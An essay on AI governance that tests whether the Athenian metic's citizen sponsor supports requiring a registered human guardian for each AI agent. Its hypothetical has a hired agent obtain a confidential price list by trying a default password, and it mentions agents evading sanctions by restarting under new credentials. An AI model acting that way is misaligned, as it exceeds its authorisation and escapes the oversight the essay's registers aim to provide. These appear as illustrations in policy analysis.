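# The Athenian metic's sponsor as a model for a named human guardian of record for AI agents

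## The proposal and the terms it uses

A metic was a free non-citizen who lived in Athens in the fifth or fourth century BC. Most were immigrants, and the rest were freed slaves. Athens required any foreigner who stayed beyond a short fixed period, probably about a month, to name a citizen as sponsor (*prostates* in Greek, roughly "one who stands in front"). The foreigner also had to start paying the *metoikion*, a yearly tax of twelve drachmas for a man. Anyone who failed to meet these requirements could face a public prosecution and, if convicted, be sold into slavery.

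Several lawyers and AI researchers now want a similar tie for AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks and act on the world as they go. In the strictest version, a register would list one named human for every agent in service, and the law would define in advance what that person owes when the agent does harm. This report calls that person the guardian of record. Whether such a rule would work depends mostly on registers, courts and money. Athens is worth studying because it kept a sponsor rule for a large working population over several generations.

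No ancient definition of a metic survives. In *A Metic was a Metic*, the historian J. D. Sosin finds that a foreigner who stayed past the time limit had to become a metic, and that he counted as one once he had a sponsor and had paid the tax. A foreigner who had overstayed and done neither was, strictly speaking, not yet a metic. Sosin also argues that Athenian law on metics did not distinguish between immigrants and freed slaves.

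Carusi, in *Patterns and Scope of the Integration of Non-Citizens*, describes metics working as craftsmen, bankers and sea traders, rowing in the fleet and fighting in the infantry. They could bring and defend lawsuits but could not sit as judges, and Athens very rarely let them own land or a house. Citizenship went by descent, so a family might live there for generations without gaining it. The ancient writer Athenaeus reports a census of about 317 BC that counted 21,000 citizens and 10,000 metics.

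### AI agents and the people behind them

Researchers do not agree on what counts as an AI agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents already in use, explicitly does not choose among the competing definitions. A workable definition is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts on the world through tools, accounts or other agents. This includes a system that opens an account with a cheaper supplier and places the order, but not a chatbot that only suggests the supplier.

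Every AI agent has a developer, who makes the model, a deployer, who puts the agent into service, and a user, who gives it tasks. One party may fill all three roles. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define deployment as putting an AI system into operational use. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that asked 272 experts to rank AI risks, defines a deployer as anyone who builds an AI system into a product or service, whether for internal use or for the public. Its definitions refer to "entities", many of which are companies. A rule that requires a named human therefore needs someone whom the usual roles don't identify.

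Suppose a sole trader sells kitchenware online. She pays an AI company to use its model, sets it up as a purchasing agent with access to her business account, tells it to keep the shop stocked at good prices, and leaves it running for months. The AI company is the developer, and she is both deployer and user. The agent watches her sales, orders stock, and makes contracts by accepting suppliers' terms. It also hires other agents, one to compare freight prices and another to negotiate with a factory abroad. She reads a summary once a month. In the fifth month, the purchasing agent commits her to a shipment she cannot pay for, and the negotiating agent, which belongs to a firm she has never heard of, gets the factory's confidential price list by trying a default password.

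Little of this is futuristic. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes commercial programming tools in which one general instruction can set off teams of sub-agents, and argues that this obscures the causal path from the user's words to the harm. Unlike a human assistant, an AI agent also has a developer. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) calls the developer a "third person in the room", because the developer has decided what the agent can do before the user types anything. The trader chose the task and the bank account, but she did not choose how the model behaves when it reaches a login page.

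In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) split the problem of working out who did what into thin and thick identity. Thin identity links an AI's action to the human or firm behind it, and they compare it to know-your-customer rules for banks. Thick identity, which is harder, distinguishes one AI agent from others as a lasting unit with its own goals. A guardian of record provides thin identity, but a register has to list agents individually, so it already needs some way to tell them apart.

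### The legal vocabulary

A legal person is a human or organisation that the law lets own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The trader and the AI company are both legal persons. Lawyers use "standing" in several senses; here it means the capacity to appear in court in one's own name, as claimant or defendant. The purchasing agent is not a legal person and has no standing, so an unpaid supplier has to pursue the trader.

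That arrangement works reasonably well for ordinary contracts. Chopra and White, in *Artificial Agents*, concluded that lawyers could account for contracts made by software without making the software a legal person. Harm is harder to deal with, and in 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons", which would make them responsible for the damage they caused. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), the aim was to give victims a party to claim against when nobody could trace the harm to a particular human's fault. The European Union has since taken the opposite approach, which Pizzetti (2025), in *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood*, describes as treating even the most advanced AI systems as products.

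The word "agent" can mislead, because it had a legal meaning before computer scientists adopted it. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) stresses that both sides must consent and that the agent must act only for the principal's benefit. Software cannot agree to such terms as an estate agent or company director can. The Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, accordingly denies that a computer program can be a principal or an agent, although *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that it qualifies this with the words "at present". *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) adds that agency law relies on penalties to discipline agents, and calls it a mistake to equate the computer scientist's agents with human ones. The trader's purchasing agent is an agent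 only in the computer scientist's sense.

Liability is the duty to pay for harm, and it comes in several kinds. Under negligence liability, the trader pays only if the harm came from her failure to take reasonable care, for instance because she set no spending limit and ignored warnings from her bank. Under strict liability, she pays even if she was careful. Vicarious liability is a duty to pay for harm done by someone else, based on one's relationship to that person. For example, an employer pays when its driver, while making deliveries, knocks down a cyclist.

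The choice of liability rule makes a large difference to the factory with the stolen price list. Under negligence, the factory has to show what a careful trader would have done about an agent that her own agent hired, and that is very unclear. Under strict liability, the factory would not have to prove this, but someone must still decide whether the trader's duty covers the conduct of hired agents. Vicarious liability fits badly because it normally makes one person liable for a wrong that another person committed, and software is not a person who can commit one. The proposal for "a named human with defined liability" is therefore incomplete until its supporters say which kind of liability they mean.

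### The argument in five steps

Set out as an argument, the comparison between metics and AI agents goes like this:

1. Metics lived and traded in a city of which they were not full members.
2. Athens tied each metic to a named citizen.
3. That tie gave the city someone who answered for the metic.
4. AI agents now act in markets and networks without legal membership.
5. So the law should tie each AI agent to a named human with defined liability.

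Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form. The proposals closest to its conclusion refer to owners, guardians or sponsors but not to Athens. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), for example, would anchor every AI agent to an identified legal person. A registrar would hold that person's identity, and others could verify that the anchor exists without learning the person's name. A legal person can be a company, so this requirement is looser than requiring a named human.

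Writers on AI who want an ancient parallel tend to choose one from Roman law. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) cites Andrew Katz and Ugo Pagallo, who both draw on the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman slave managed and that could limit the owner's liability for the slave's dealings. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, instead draw parallels with ships, which a court can seize when the owner is out of reach, and with the Whanganui River in New Zealand, a legal person towards which the local Māori have duties of guardianship. Jones (2015) applied the Athenian sponsor to a different modern question, offering him as a precedent for private sponsorship of Syrian asylum seekers. The comparison between metics and AI agents has no published defence, so it has to be judged on its own merits.

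The first two premises are well supported. Historians disagree about how burdensome metic status was, but not about whether metics were required to have a sponsor. The fourth premise is also true, though metics had partial membership and AI agents have none. Leibo and colleagues give the extreme case of an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. The lack of a named human is most obvious in that case, but a name in a register also helps least there, unless someone has a duty to replace the dead guardian.

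Premise 3 is shakier, in large part because "answered for" is imprecise. *No One to Blame* (2026) uses a more exact definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. A person is accountable to a body, such as a court, if he must explain and justify his conduct to it, it can question and judge him, and he may then face consequences. In popular accounts, an Athenian sponsor was accountable in at least some of these ways for what his metic did. The Spectator Australia's *Ancient and modern* column, for example, has the citizen "stand surety" for the metic, which would mean that he paid if the metic defaulted. But the column also has metics paying their tax monthly, while the ancient lexicon of Harpokration has them paying yearly, so it is not a strong source on details. Carusi describes a more modest role, a kind of patron who acted for the metic at registration and in legal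 proceedings. If the sponsor did no more than that, Athens is a precedent only for requiring a named sponsor, and the case for making him pay needs other support.

Even if premise 3 holds, the move to step 5 needs defending, because the first four steps describe what happens and the fifth recommends a law. That move assumes that the tie between metic and sponsor did something for Athens that is worth having now, and that a tie between a human and a piece of software would do the same.

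One good reason to doubt the proposal is that the register may name the wrong party. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially concerning model developers. Naming the kitchenware trader as guardian of record does nothing to close those gaps and may even help the developer, who can now point to her as the responsible party.

There is a deeper disagreement about how much any human's liability can achieve. The legal scholar Jack Balkin argued in 2015 that the key question for the law is how to allocate rights and duties among human beings when robots cause benefits or injuries. On that view, a guardian of record is a natural answer. Arbel and colleagues reply that agents already take countless decisions which "no human conceives of, reviews, or ratifies", so penalties aimed at the human will often leave the agent's behaviour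 unchanged. They want penalties to reach the AI's own resources as well. Their scheme still keeps an identifiable human owner behind every agent, so although they dispute that a named human is enough, they leave the argument for having one largely intact.

The more ordinary worry is that the person named in the register may be unable to pay. A trader whose only assets are a van and some unsold kettles cannot cover a large loss, even if she has a strict duty to pay for it. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof.

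## What the Athenian sponsor did

The relevance of the Athenian example to guardians who cannot pay depends on whether an Athenian sponsor ever had to pay. The evidence is thin, and much of what popular accounts say about sponsors comes from dictionaries that scholars compiled centuries after classical Athens. It is easier to reconstruct how a foreigner became a metic, and the steps give some idea of how much a sponsor had to do.

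### From visitor to metic

Aristophanes of Byzantium, a scholar who worked around 200 BC (not the comic playwright), wrote that a foreigner arriving in Athens counted as a visitor and paid no tax for a set number of days, which he did not specify. Anyone who stayed longer became a metic and owed the tax. Akrigg (2019), in *Population Size 2*, a chapter on how many non-citizens lived in Athens, calls the usual figure of thirty days plausible, and nobody can be much more definite than that.

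The limit applied regardless of the visitor's plans. The best evidence is an Athenian decree honouring Straton of Sidon, a city in Phoenicia. A rider to the decree let Sidonians who lived and held civic rights at home visit Athens for trade without paying the metoikion. It also exempted them from funding a festival chorus and contributing to a special levy, two expenses that fell on rich metics. Sosin infers in *A Metic was a Metic* that other merchants who stayed too long had to become metics, even if they had a house and a vote elsewhere and intended to return.

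Passing the limit only made the foreigner liable. He still had to find a citizen to be his sponsor and pay. Modern translators usually render the Greek phrase for the first of these steps as "to register a sponsor", but the Suda, a Byzantine encyclopedia, explains it as simply "to have a sponsor", and only Harpokration's lexicon refers to writing the sponsor in. If a clerk did write the name down, he may have done so when registering the sponsor, when registering the metic, or just when taking the money. Sosin concludes, "We know nothing concrete about any formal registration of prostatai." Athens is therefore a weak precedent for a register of guardians, because the register is the part of the Athenian system with the least evidence.

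The tax is better attested. Vagios (2018), in *The Citizenship Debates, Lysias, and the Metics in Athens after the Restoration*, gives the yearly rate as twelve drachmas for a man and six for a woman. How heavy this was depends on wages, which are uncertain. Almost all the builders of the Erechtheum, a temple on the Acropolis, earned one drachma a day in the late fifth century. Akrigg warns that the building accounts may record an unusual situation and that the normal wage may have been three obols, or half a drachma. A man's tax therefore came to twelve days' pay at the builders' rate, or twenty-four at the lower one. A woman's came to six or twelve days' pay at the same rates, though she may well have earned less.

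On one estimate that Akrigg discusses, two and a half obols a day bought a family of four very basic rations of barley, oil and wine. The tax of twelve drachmas, or seventy-two obols, would have fed that family for about twenty-nine days. Vagios thinks the amount was probably not particularly high. A labourer would certainly have noticed it, but it wouldn't have ruined him.

Vagios also thinks metics quite likely paid in monthly instalments. He infers this from the yearly sum of twelve drachmas, so it is a guess, but it makes the monthly payments in The Spectator Australia's column look less like a mistake. Some ancient lexicographers add a further three obols and disagree about who paid them and which official took them. Sosin suggests the three obols may have been a filing fee.

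Payment left a written record, which could decide whether a metic was sold. In the twenty-fifth speech in the Demosthenes collection, a man quarrels with a woman who had once saved him and drags her to the *poleterion*, the office of the officials who handled sales for the state. The speaker says she would have been sold if her tax had not been on record there. He does not mention any list of sponsors.

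A metic may also have had to enrol in a deme, one of the local districts of Athenian territory. The historians Philippe Gauthier and David Whitehead both hold that fifth-century sponsors helped their metics to do this. This is a sensible suggestion, since a newcomer would have wanted someone the local officials knew. Whitehead was sure that demes kept registers of metics, but he admitted that how metics got onto them remains obscure. Sosin is more doubtful about the whole idea. He points to a speaker in Demosthenes who, in defending his citizenship, asks where he has ever paid the metoikion but doesn't ask which deme registered him as a metic, though he could have.

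If Gauthier and Whitehead are right, the most concrete job anyone has found for the sponsor is helping with enrolment, which he could have finished in a morning.

### The lexicographers and the orators

The larger claims come from ancient reference works. Harpokration wrote his lexicon to explain words in the Athenian orators, probably in the second century AD, some five hundred years after the speeches. According to his entry, each metic chose a citizen as his sponsor "concerning all his own and common affairs", meaning both private and public business. The Suda, from about the tenth century AD, goes further. In its account, the metic pays his tax through the sponsor every year "and manages everything else" through him. Read literally, this would mean that a metic could hardly do any business on his own.

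The orators give a different impression, and they were speaking to juries of citizens, some of whom were presumably sponsors. Sosin looks at three passages in Lysias and Demosthenes that mention metics putting down the tax, and the sponsor has no role in any of them. Whitehead thought the verb might even suggest that the metic paid in person.

This silence weakens the Suda's account but doesn't refute it, because the speakers mention the tax to make a point about somebody's status and had no reason to say who delivered the payment. Two of the three passages concern Athenians who lived as metics in other cities, rather than metics in Athens. One of them, Philon, left Athens during the civil war at the end of the fifth century and settled in the border town of Oropus.

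A Byzantine compiler writing centuries later could not observe metics and their sponsors himself, so he relied on older reference works, whose authors had relied on speeches and comedies. At each stage someone could drop a qualification or turn one speaker's claim about one case into a general rule. There are clear signs of such errors in the Suda. In one entry the metic acts through his sponsor, while in another the two run the metic's affairs jointly. Sosin has to correct a verb in the second entry before it makes sense. Elsewhere in the Suda, two legal actions whose Greek names differ by one letter are confused: the prosecution for having no sponsor and a suit against freed slaves.

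Still, it would be rash to dismiss the lexicographers. Harpokration cites a speech that Hypereides, a fourth-century orator, wrote for a prosecution on this charge. The speech no longer survives complete, so we can't tell whether Harpokration read in it a fuller statement of the sponsor's duties than historians have now, or was just spelling out what "one who stands in front" ought to mean.

So historians disagree, and Vagios sets out their views. Some think that a metic needed a sponsor only to register, and that the sponsor owed him nothing afterwards. Others think the sponsor was the metic's permanent legal representative. A middle view is that he was the metic's general guarantor and probably the first person the metic would ask for legal help, but that the metic could go to court without him. The court cases below suggest that "guarantor" is too strong a word for the evidence.

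Cuniberti (2024), in *Les rôles non institutionnels de représentation et de protection dans la Grèce*, gives the sponsor a fuller role, as the resident foreigner's representative and protector. He builds on Aeschylus's tragedy *Suppliants*, from about 463 BC, in which the daughters of Danaus arrive in Argos from Egypt and beg the king for protection. The play uses the words for both metic and sponsor (*prostates*). But it is a myth set in another city, and a poet could call a protector a *prostates* without meaning a legal office. Athenians also used the word for the leading politician of the day, the "prostates of the people", and Cuniberti himself stresses that no law defined that position.

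Sosin finds nothing in the sources about replacing a sponsor who had died, moved away or withdrawn. If every payment and lawsuit had to go through the sponsor, his death would have halted the metic's business, and we would expect some trace of a procedure for finding another. Its absence supports the view that the sponsor mattered only at registration, but only slightly, because so much else about metics has also left no trace.

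### Whether he answered for the metic

Neither Sosin nor Vagios cites a text in which a sponsor pays a metic's debt or is penalized for a metic's crime, and no such text seems to survive. Even the Suda's broad phrase does not show that sponsors were liable. It describes the metic as managing his affairs through the sponsor, and a person can manage someone else's affairs, as a solicitor does, without being liable for that person's debts.

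Lysias wrote *Against Pancleon, Showing that He was not a Plataean* (translated 1930) for a client who had a grievance against Pancleon. The client went to the cloth-cleaner's shop where Pancleon worked and, taking him for a metic, summoned him before the polemarch, the official who handled foreigners' cases. Pancleon replied that he was a Plataean, one of the refugees to whom Athens had given citizenship, and that he belonged to the deme of Decelea.

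The client then asked around the city. He tried the barber's shop where the Deceleans gathered, but nobody there knew Pancleon. He tried the fresh-cheese market, where the Plataeans met on the last day of each month, and one of them said he had a runaway slave of that name. The client also learned that Pancleon was already a defendant in other suits before the polemarch and had lost some of them, including one to Aristodicus. Pancleon fled to Thebes for a time, missed the date for payment, and eventually settled the debt on whatever terms he could get.

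No sponsor appears in this story. The client does not ask Pancleon to name one, nor does he mention Aristodicus looking for one when the money failed to arrive. If sponsors had been liable for metics' debts, a creditor whose debtor had run off to Thebes would have had an obvious person to sue.

One speech is limited evidence. Pancleon denied being a metic, and if he was a runaway slave, he may never have had a sponsor. The client also tells the story to suit himself. But he reports that Pancleon lost earlier suits before the polemarch, and in those too, Pancleon is the only person who settles the debt.

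In the speech, some of Pancleon's supporters stand surety for him on one occasion, but they aren't his sponsors. When Pancleon's alleged master seized him in the street, they gave security that they would produce him the next day, but in the end they carried him off by force. According to Vagios, a prosecutor could demand that a metic provide sureties, which could seriously disadvantage a poor man.

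This seems to me the best evidence against the popular account. If every metic already had a citizen bound to pay for him, a prosecutor would have had little reason to demand sureties, and a poor metic would have had no trouble producing one. A sponsor could presumably volunteer as surety, and perhaps many did, but he would then have been liable because he had agreed to stand surety in that case, not because he was the metic's sponsor.

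Some of the texts that people cite as evidence of the sponsor's responsibility are about reputation. In *On the Peace*, a political pamphlet from the middle of the fourth century BC, Isocrates complains that Athenians judge metics by the sponsors they choose, yet do not expect others to judge Athens by its leaders. He is playing on the word *prostates*, which meant both "sponsor" and "leader". In this passage, a disreputable sponsor makes his metic look disreputable. If the sponsor were answering for the metic, the metic's conduct would have to reflect on the sponsor. A sponsor may well have been embarrassed if his metic turned out to be a thief, but Isocrates does not mention this, and embarrassment is different from an obligation to compensate the victim.

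In George Norlin's English translation of the passage, metics choose patrons "to represent them", which sounds like a legal role. Norlin admits in a note that he had to translate freely to keep the pun. He also asserts in the note that a foreign resident could enjoy the state's protection only through a citizen patron. That was the older view, and he gives no evidence for it there.

There is better evidence that the sponsor had a role in a metic's access to court. Aristotle argues in *Politics* that the right to sue and be sued does not make someone a citizen. He adds that resident aliens "in many places" do not have even this right completely, because they are obliged to have a patron. Aristotle was himself a metic in Athens, so he presumably knew the rules there. But he doesn't name Athens, and "in many places" implies that some cities had a different rule. If he meant to include Athens,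 then a metic needed his sponsor in some way to use the courts, but the sponsor did not necessarily owe anything when the metic lost.

This leaves the third premise of the argument for a guardian of record poorly supported. The sources do not describe an Athenian court or official questioning, judging or penalising a sponsor over what his metic had done, as accountability in Bovens's sense would require. Too little evidence survives to rule out that this happened, but nobody has found an Athenian rule that made a named person liable, so Athens can't be cited as a precedent for one.

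### What metics did for themselves

Metics did a good deal without a sponsor's visible help. By the fourth century the polemarch, originally a military commander, spent much of his time on foreigners' lawsuits. According to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, a treatise from Aristotle's school, he brought to court for metics the cases that another official, the archon, brought for citizens. These included inheritance disputes, so some metics evidently left valuable estates. Apart from the ban on land and houses, Sosin knows of no limit on how immigrant metics disposed of their property. They could own money, goods and slaves, and could lose them in lawsuits.

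Metics did not have the same legal rights as citizens. Vagios notes that a metic could not himself start a prosecution for *hubris*, a grave kind of assault, and had to rely on a citizen willing to bring it for him. On Vagios's account any willing citizen would do, and the sponsor had no special duty to step in, though it would have been a natural task for him. The penalty for murder also depended on the victim's status, since a man who murdered a citizen could face death, while the court that tried the murderer of a metic could impose nothing worse than exile.

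Historians know more of this kind of detail about Lysias, who wrote the speech against Pancleon, than about any other metic. He was born in Athens to a father from Syracuse, and at fifteen he joined a new Greek colony at Thurii in southern Italy. Nearly twenty years later the colony expelled him and 300 others for being too friendly to Athens. He returned to Athens, where he counted as a metic even though he had been born there.

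Lysias's family was rich. Akrigg puts the workshop of his brother Polemarchus among the businesses of the wealthiest men in Athens. When oligarchs known as the Thirty took power in 404 BC, Lysias backed the democrats who fought them. According to the ancient biography that Vagios follows, he gave 2,000 drachmas and 200 shields, helped pay for 300 mercenaries, and persuaded an old friend to give two talents (12,000 drachmas). The 2,000 drachmas alone would have paid his metic tax for 166 years. The biography, like the lexicons, is a late source, so the exact sums may be unreliable.

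After the democrats won, their leader Thrasyboulos proposed giving citizenship to those who had helped, and Lysias was briefly a citizen. Another democrat, Archinos, then had the decree cancelled on procedural grounds. Lysias became a metic again, and neither his money nor his service gave him a right to any other status.

Lysias also went to court on his own account. In his speech *Against Eratosthenes*, he attacks one of the Thirty over the killing of Polemarchus. Bakewell (1999) observes in *Lysias 12 and Lysias 31* that the speech compares some metics favourably with some citizens. But it dates from about the time of Lysias's brief citizenship, so he may have given it as an Athenian rather than as a metic. The polemarch's ordinary caseload is therefore safer evidence for metics' rights in court. Lysias's career is better evidence of how much property a metic could control. A man who equipped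 hundreds of soldiers seems unlikely to have needed a sponsor to manage everything for him.

### Why Athens wanted a sponsor at all

If metics could trade, hold property and defend themselves in court, it isn't obvious why the city insisted on a sponsor. The legal historian Stephen Todd, whom Vagios quotes with approval, thinks the sponsor had "a primarily symbolic function". On this view, a foreigner who lived in Athens without one insulted the citizens by blurring the line between himself and them. Lysias's attack on Philon fits this reading. He expected the audience to despise a citizen who had chosen to pay the metic tax and live under a sponsor in another town, and the attack works only if they thought having a sponsor was humiliating.

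The possible date of the rule also supports this. Watson (2010), in *The Origin of Metic Status at Athens*, argues from population figures that metic status did not exist in 480 BC. Athens then had perhaps 25,000 to 30,000 adult male citizens. At a generous growth rate of 0.5 per cent a year, it would have had about 29,000 to 35,000 by 450, but the estimates for that year are 40,000 to 50,000. Watson explains the gap of roughly 11,000 to 15,000 by supposing that immigrants were still becoming citizens. He suggests that Athens created metic status in 451/0 BC, when Perikles's law restricted citizenship to people with two Athenian parents.

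The argument has weak points. Its starting figures are estimates based on the size of fleets and armies, and a modest error in either one would shrink the gap. The word for metic also appears awkwardly early for the argument, in a play of 472 BC and in a deme's law from about 460. Whitehead took the law as proof that Athens had an official definition of metics by then.

But if Watson is even roughly right, Athens began to require sponsors at about the time it stopped turning immigrants into citizens. The rule would then have been one of the ways the city kept immigrants and citizens apart. Requiring every metic to have a citizen above him was enough for that purpose, even if the citizen did nothing more.

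## The penalty for having no sponsor

An Athenian sponsor may have done very little, but a foreigner who lived in Athens without one risked a prosecution called the *graphe aprostasiou*, roughly "indictment for lack of a sponsor".

The Suda gives three grounds for the charge: the defendant had no sponsor, had not paid the metoikion tax, or claimed to be a citizen after getting onto the citizen rolls improperly. The ancient lexicographer Pollux mentions the sponsor and the tax but not the false claim to citizenship. Athens had a separate charge for passing as a citizen, so the Suda's compiler may have confused the two, though the offences could easily have overlapped.

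Athens had no public prosecutor and relied on volunteers to bring most offences against the city to court. The Suda says the charge of having no sponsor could be brought by "he who wishes", the usual Athenian formula for any volunteer. The case went to the polemarch. In *The Athenian Constitution*, Aristotle says this official sorted foreigners' ordinary lawsuits into ten groups and passed them on by lot, after which most went to arbitrators. The polemarch brought cases about sponsors to court himself.

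Hypereides's lost speech for such a case was *Against Aristagora*. In the translation of Harpokration's lexicon by DC3, a classics computing group at Duke University, the entry on the charge cites Hypereides's "second speech" against her, so there were evidently at least two. Harpokration does not report the verdict.

### Zobia at the sales office

Zobia was a metic whose tax record saved her from being sold. Her story is in Demosthenes's *Against Aristogeiton I* (translated 1935), a speech for the prosecution of Aristogeiton, a politician who often prosecuted others. According to the speaker, Aristogeiton once broke out of prison and hid with Zobia, who had probably been his lover. She sheltered him during the first days of the search, then gave him a tunic, a cloak and eight drachmas, which was more than her metic tax for a year, and sent him to Megara.

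When he was back in Athens and doing well, she reminded him of this and asked for something in return. He hit her and threw her out of his house. When she kept complaining to people she knew, he dragged her to the sales office, run by officials called the *poletai*. They found her tax on record and did not sell her.

The speaker assumes that they would otherwise have sold Zobia herself, and not just her belongings. He also calls her "protector", presumably her sponsor, as a witness. This is rare evidence of an Athenian sponsor helping someone, but his help comes afterwards, as testimony at another person's trial. In the speaker's account, the sponsor does not come to the sales office to help her.

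There is no jury in the story either. Aristogeiton seizes Zobia with his own hands, and the Greek verb for this is related to *apagoge*, an arrest in which the accuser took the offender to officials. Perhaps the poletai could sell a tax defaulter without a trial. Or perhaps a trial would have followed, and the speaker left it out because it spoiled the story. In *A Metic was a Metic*, Sosin reasonably uses the passage as his main evidence for the penalty on conviction, but the passage does not mention a conviction.

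The Suda's entry on the poletai lists people who came under their authority, including those who failed to pay a wartime levy, those convicted of passing as citizens, and metics without a sponsor. According to the entry, the poletai sold these people's *property* and paid the money into the treasury. If this is right, an unsponsored metic lost his goods but perhaps not his freedom.

The speech is probably the better guide. The Suda's compiler applied one phrase to a mixed list, and selling property is the penalty one would expect for the people on it who had failed to pay a levy. The two accounts are also compatible, since a person the city sold as a slave would hardly have kept his goods. Athens also sold people in similar cases. Forsdyke, in *Slave Agency and Citizenship in Classical Athens*, discusses the procedure for young men who applied to join a deme as citizens at eighteen. If the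 deme's members voted that an applicant was not free, he could appeal to a court, and if he lost, the city sold him.

Scholars have doubted since antiquity that Demosthenes wrote the speech. Choustoulaki (2019), in *[Demosthenes] 25 Against Aristogeiton* reviews the dispute. Dionysius of Halicarnassus, a critic of the first century BC, rejected the speech because of its style. In 2018 Edward Harris argued that it was a rhetorical exercise from the Hellenistic period, after the age of the great Athenian orators. He pointed to mistakes about Athenian law and to fifty-six words that occur in no other Athenian court speech.

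Choustoulaki replies that only six of the fifty-six are new once you look beyond court speeches, and she thinks Demosthenes wrote the speech. The alleged legal mistakes also warrant caution. In the 1880s the scholar Lipsius faulted the speech for saying that Athens drew lots for its jurors twice. A few years later an editor published the rediscovered *Constitution of the Athenians*, which describes both draws.

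The speech's date matters more here than its author. If anyone delivered it to an Athenian jury in the fourth century, the jurors knew what happened to metics who had not paid, so the speaker would have been foolish to invent the penalty, though he could have invented the cloak and the eight drachmas. But if Harris is right, Zobia may never have existed, and the sale may be a later writer's idea of Athenian law.

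### Freed slaves and their former owners

The Suda confuses this charge with the *dike apostasiou*, a private suit that only a former owner could bring against a freed slave. According to Harpokration, the owner could sue if the freed slave left him, named somebody else as sponsor, or failed to do what the laws required. A freed slave who lost became a slave again, and one who won was free for good.

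So this private suit protected the former owner's claim on a particular person, while the public charge protected the city's interest in every resident foreigner having some sponsor. Sosin argues that many historians must be wrong to think that the public charge applied only to immigrants and the private suit only to freed slaves.

Sosin starts from the rule that a sponsor had to be a citizen. Metics could own and free slaves, but a slave freed by a metic could not name his former owner as sponsor. He had to name someone else, and the former owner could not sue him for it. If the public charge covered only immigrants, nobody could have prosecuted such a freed slave for staying in Athens without naming a sponsor or paying tax. Sosin thinks Athenian laws were not usually so badly designed, and concludes that the public charge must have covered everyone who was supposed to have a sponsor.

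On balance, Sosin is probably right, though his argument is weakest where it assumes that the Athenians would have noticed the gap and closed it. The historian P. J. Rhodes, whom Forsdyke quotes on a different point, remarks that "Athenian law is not renowned for its tidiness." Some scholars also think that freed slaves were not strictly metics. Politeia's *Lexicon of Citizenship* places them closer to *nothoi*, people of illegitimate birth. But it also states that they needed a sponsor and paid a residence tax, and a city that imposed both duties presumably had some way to punish people who neglected them. The Suda's wording also supports Sosin, since it allows the charge against anyone who seemed to be a metic, with no exception for freed slaves.

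If the guardian is meant to help people harmed by AI agents, the private suit is the wrong part of Athenian law to copy, because it tied a freed slave to one patron for that patron's benefit. A modern equivalent would let an AI company stop its customers from moving their agents to another guardian, which would benefit the company but not anyone the agents had harmed.

### What could replace the sale

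Athens punished the foreigner who lacked a sponsor, and the penalty was slavery. He had about a month to find a sponsor, which meant asking a citizen for a favour and paying a modest tax. These demands were so small compared with slavery that even a slight risk of prosecution made it sensible to comply. Athens is not known to have penalised sponsors, and it did not need to force citizens into the role, because foreigners had a strong reason to ask them.

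A penalty probably could not deter an AI agent as it could the foreigner, and in any case the deployer normally decides whether to register the agent. A modern penalty therefore has to apply to the deployer, or to someone else who can stop the agent from running.

A fine on the deployer is the closest match to the Athenian rule, since it falls on the person who could have registered and didn't. Suppose it costs the kitchenware trader £100 to register her purchasing agent, and the authorities find one unregistered agent in fifty. If she cares only about money, the fine has to be more than £5,000 to make registering cheaper. Plenty of traders would register even if the fine were much smaller, because they don't want trouble. But someone hiding behind a shell company will not worry much about a fine, since the authorities have to find him before they can collect it.

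Refusing service avoids this problem because nobody has to find the deployer. Leibo and colleagues suggest that an AI could need a registration certificate to operate in the economy at all. The companies that run the underlying models would check an agent's credentials, and other agents would have to refuse to deal with a sanctioned agent or risk sanctions themselves. If the trader's agent had no certificate, a freight company's system would turn it away. She would find out when her kettles failed to arrive, and would then register the agent, probably the same day.

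Having businesses refuse unsponsored agents would deter people whose agents need to deal with respectable firms. It would do much less to stop an agent that sends fraudulent invoices to pensioners, because pensioners won't check certificates. A supplier who refuses a paying customer also loses the sale, so he has little reason to refuse unless the law penalises him for accepting. Athens seems to have managed without such a penalty, as none of the sources on the charge of having no sponsor mentions one for trading with an unsponsored foreigner.

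Revoking an agent's certificate has no effect on an agent that never had one. It is more like the Athenian treatment of a metic who had enrolled properly and then stopped paying, a case Sosin thinks the public charge also covered. Revocation would work best on a guardian with something to lose. In one version that Leibo and colleagues describe, whoever registers an agent puts down a deposit and forfeits it if the agent breaks the rules. But a large deposit also gives people a reason never to register, so there must also be a penalty for those who don't.

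Shutting the agent down at least stops it from doing further harm. The company that supplies the model or the servers could do this, and a deployer who was making money from the agent would lose that income. But someone who runs a downloaded model on his own computer has no supplier to cut him off. Unlike a metic put up for auction, an agent can also start again as a copy with new credentials, which Leibo and colleagues compare to a "phoenix company" set up to escape the debts of an old one.

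Shutting an agent down suddenly could also do more damage than leaving it unregistered. The same paper warns about agents that become essential to a supply chain or a payment system while nobody identifiable is in charge of them. If such an agent's guardian dies, switching it off that night would harm everyone who depends on it. A better rule would give users something like the Athenian month to find a new guardian or move to another system.

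Leibo and colleagues also consider a harsher penalty, based on medieval outlawry. A court could declare someone an outlaw, which took away the protection of the law and allowed private individuals to punish him. In the modern version, an agent that had done harm would lose its registration and could no longer use the best models or trade with law-abiding systems. Others could even have an incentive to seize its assets, with no liability for doing so.

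Outlawry is attractive when the state is weak or the culprit is out of reach. It is a poor fit for an agent whose only fault is that nobody has registered it. When Athens sold an unsponsored foreigner, the penalty was brutal, but it put him under an owner. An outlawed agent, by contrast, is still at large and can deal only with those who don't check certificates. Leibo and colleagues themselves say that the sanction would push such agents into either irrelevance or "the informal economy". Irrelevance would be fine, but an informal economy of AI agents with no guardians is what the register was supposed to prevent.

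The most promising combination is refusal of service and fines. Refusal would reach most ordinary deployers, and fines would give businesses a reason to check certificates. Regulators could reserve shutdown for agents that were doing harm or whose month had run out.

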